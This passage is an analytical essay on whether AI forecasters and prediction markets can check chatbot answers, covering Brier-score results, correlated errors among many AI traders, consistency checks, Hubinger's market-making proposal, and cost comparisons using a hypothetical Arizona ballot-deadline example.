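A new contract on a chatbot's answer has no price worth copying, so the relevant evidence is how well AI systems forecast without one. The baseline models' 51.5 isn't a fair guide, because they lacked the research tools that competing systems use. Alur and colleagues tested Bridgewater's system on 76 ForecastBench platform questions, with and without search, and with and without the market price. They blocked the main prediction market websites to keep it from looking up prices.

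| Brier score | No price shown | Price shown |
|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Model with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The market price alone scored 0.096, so the system did slightly better than the market when it could search but couldn't see the price. It kept most of its skill without a price to copy. Superforecasters, who saw the price, scored 0.074, so the system needed to see the price to match them.

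Because these questions had already been settled, the system might have found some of the answers online. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this risk as a reason to distrust claims that AI matches superforecasters. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results leaked later information. When they replaced every heavily suspect forecast with 50%, the system's Brier score on the full benchmark worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166.

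Another test used live markets, where no answer could leak. On the 64 markets that closed within about a week and a half, the system scored 0.100 without seeing prices, compared with 0.111 for the market. Without search it scored 0.361, far worse than saying 50% every time. The sample is too small to show that the system beat the market, but the effect of search is large.

The Metaculus tournaments also suggest that the best systems can forecast without copying, at least when the news covers the subject. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, although some bots may have found prices for similar questions on other sites. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date.

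This evidence doesn't show how well AI forecasters would do on very obscure questions. Alur and colleagues selected the live markets with the same liquidity filter as their main test set, which excluded any market with fewer than 5,000 contracts traded. An AI system checking Arizona's deadline for fixing a ballot signature would find little news and several out-of-date web pages.

### Predicting replications

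Claims in research papers are narrower, and few people have written about any one of them. In 2025 the Center for Open Science, which coordinated SCORE's replications, began a competition for automated methods that predict whether such claims will replicate. Its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* compares each team's best model across three rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
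|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams that beat a Brier score of 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

In *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the models' median AUC was 0.53 in the first round, barely better than chance, and 0.66 in the second. In the second round, 78% of the claims they rated highest replicated, compared with 33% of those they rated lowest. Human forecasters in SCORE had a median AUC of 0.76, but on a different set of only 37 claims.

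Teams in the second round could train their models on the first round's results, and both sets of claims came from SCORE. The third set came from a project on health behaviour, where 46% of claims replicated, compared with 52 to 55% in the first two sets. The models still ranked claims fairly well, but many of their probabilities were too high. A model trained to find errors in one chatbot's election answers might have the same trouble with a new chatbot, or with questions about tax.

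Beating 0.25 is also a low standard. The Center for Open Science said before the third round that models would need to score below 0.20 consistently to be a real solution. Counting only each team's best model, chosen after the results were known, overstates the performance a sponsor should expect, because a sponsor has to pick a model in advance.

Mixing people with trading programs hasn't clearly helped either. In April 2023, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues ran markets on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields, which they report in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026). The programs weren't language models. The researchers had trained them on 402 earlier replications, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics and where it appeared.

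When the programs traded alone, every price ended between 61 and 76 cents, so their markets predicted success for all 30 claims and were correct on 17. Markets that mixed programs and researchers were correct on 16. Brier scores calculated from the published prices were 0.249 for the programs and 0.246 for the mixed markets. Giving every claim a 57% chance, the actual success rate, would also have scored 0.246.

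On 15 of the claims, researchers trading without programs scored 0.244 and the mixed markets scored 0.258. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that mixed markets matched or beat the programs in most fields, but five claims per field are too few to support that. The programs could change individual prices a lot. On one psychology claim that failed to replicate, people trading alone took the price down to 17 cents, while the mixed market closed at 57. People alone ended at 23 cents on a sociology claim that did replicate, compared with 77 in the mixed market.

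### A hundred forecasters worth fewer than two

If AI forecasts are cheap, a sponsor might hope to make up for their faults by buying a lot of them. This works only if the forecasters make different mistakes. Suppose n forecasters have errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

Independent forecasters would have a variance of σ²/n, so the group is worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones.

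| Forecasters | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic, since it falls within the range for Kota's three AI judges. At that level, a hundred forecasters provide less information than two independent ones, and adding thousands more would barely help.

Tests of real forecasters fit this pattern. When Alur and colleagues averaged ten runs of their system, the Brier score fell from 0.118 to 0.114, and in a related test most of the gain came from the first five runs. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the best bot scored −4.5 against the professionals on its own, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, while the ten best scored −0.3. The extra bots were weaker forecasters, but many of their mistakes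 would have cancelled out if those mistakes had been unrelated.

Shared mistakes are especially dangerous when AI traders bet on claims made by AI. Suppose five chatbots give Arizona voters an old deadline because most websites still list it. A hundred AI traders then search the same websites and agree with the chatbots. A reader would see a busy market and a price implying near certainty, although all the trades relied on the same outdated information.

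Statistical corrections could make this worse. Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, so Alur and colleagues multiply the log-odds of their system's forecasts by √3. That improved accuracy on their benchmarks, but it would raise an 88% chance that the Arizona answer is true to 97%.

A hundred mistaken AI systems would outvote the election lawyer, but in a market she could profit by correcting them. With b at $13.60, she would earn about $48 for correcting a false answer priced at 97 cents, compared with $29 for one priced at 88 cents. This is a good reason to prefer a market to an average of AI forecasts, as long as whoever settles the contract doesn't share the mistake.

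AI forecasters make a different shared error on claims about AI. They have underestimated AI progress, just as human forecasters have. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. More AI traders making the same error would have made the low price look better supported. Some might also run a model from the company whose claim they were pricing, so a sponsor would want to know which model each trader used.

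### Tests that don't need the answer

A sponsor can catch some bad forecasts before the outcome is known by checking whether they are consistent with each other. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 70% chance that a company will release a model by June but only a 60% chance that it will do so by September. Manifold's traders made the same kind of mistake about mathematical conjectures. At those prices, a trader could sell the June contract for 70 cents, buy the September one for 60, and make at least 10 cents whatever happened. This guaranteed profit measures how inconsistent the forecasts are.

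The same method works for AI claims. The probability that Arizona voters have five business days plus the probability that they have five calendar days shouldn't exceed 100%, and a question should get the same answer in English and Spanish. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues found that AI forecasters with more consistent answers also tended to have better Brier scores.

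Conditional questions allow another check. A forecaster's probability that two events both happen should equal its probability for the first multiplied by its probability for the second if the first happens. This check could be useful because, according to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

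But a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. One that gives every chatbot answer an 88% chance of being true, and its opposite 12%, passes the simplest check without using any information about Arizona. A model that relies on the old deadline will consistently reject the new one in both languages. Training a model to pass these checks might only make its mistakes more consistent.

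Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to look for the missing evidence instead. His *AI safety via market making* (2020) describes training two models together. The first, the "market", predicts what a human will believe about a question after reading all the arguments. The second is rewarded for how far its arguments shift that prediction. The human reads the arguments, and the process continues until no new argument changes the prediction.

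For the Arizona question, the first model might start at 88%. The second could then quote the new law, which would move the prediction close to zero, and an old web page would no longer move it back. No money changes hands, and nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. But the human might believe a persuasive but false argument, and the first model would then learn to predict that false belief.

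Experiments on related methods suggest that arguments need factual support. Kota's AI judges became less accurate when they debated. Alur and colleagues asked a model to read ten forecasts with their reasoning and produce a better one. It gave too much weight to unusual opinions and scored 0.117, worse than the 0.114 of a simple average. When the model could also search for information to settle the disagreements, it scored 0.113. Neither experiment trained models in the way Hubinger proposed, but both are a reason to let the human check a quoted law before believing it.

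### Is the market still needed?

If an AI system can estimate the chance that each answer is false, a sponsor can publish those estimates and send the doubtful answers to a lawyer without opening a market. The next table shows how this would work on 10,000 chatbot answers, 1,200 of them false, with each of the two imaginary AI judges. It assumes $1 per AI check and $50 per legal check.

| | AI errs equally often on true and false answers | AI shares half of the chatbot's errors |
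|---|---|---|
| Answers sent to the lawyer | 1,960 | 1,000 |
| Total cost | $108,000 | $60,000 |
| False answers found | 1,080 | 600 |
| False answers missed | 120 | 600 |

Both versions cost far less than the $500,000 needed for a lawyer to check everything. The second is cheaper only because it misses more errors, and the sponsor can't tell from the AI's own answers which version it has bought. The lawyer can find out by checking a random sample of the answers the AI accepted. If she checked 200 of them, for another $10,000, she would expect to find about three false ones with the first version and 13 with the second.

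A market could still attract people who know something the AI system has missed, such as an Arizona election official. But the sponsor could reach the same official by promising $50 to anyone who proves a published answer wrong, much like Hanson's accuracy bonds. A reward is easier to understand than a market, and there is no price for the chatbot company to move for a few dollars. For facts that somebody can look up, AI checks, random audits and a reward for corrections would probably do most of what a market could.

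The case for markets is stronger on questions about the future, where nobody can prove a forecast wrong in advance and useful information is spread among many people. Alur and colleagues tested their AI system on 322 fairly busy markets, at five dates for each. The system was less accurate than the market, with a Brier score of 0.126 against 0.111, but a mixture with about two-thirds of the weight on the market scored 0.106, better than either alone. The system's forecasts therefore contained useful information that the market prices did not.

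A sponsor could combine the two by opening each market at the AI system's forecast. Nobody could then earn money by trading on information already reflected in the forecast, so the whole subsidy would go to people and programs that improved on it. Perhaps nobody would trade on most niche questions. For each of those, the sponsor would spend about a dollar on the forecast and nothing on the market maker, and readers would see the AI's estimate, including any mistake it shared with the chatbot.
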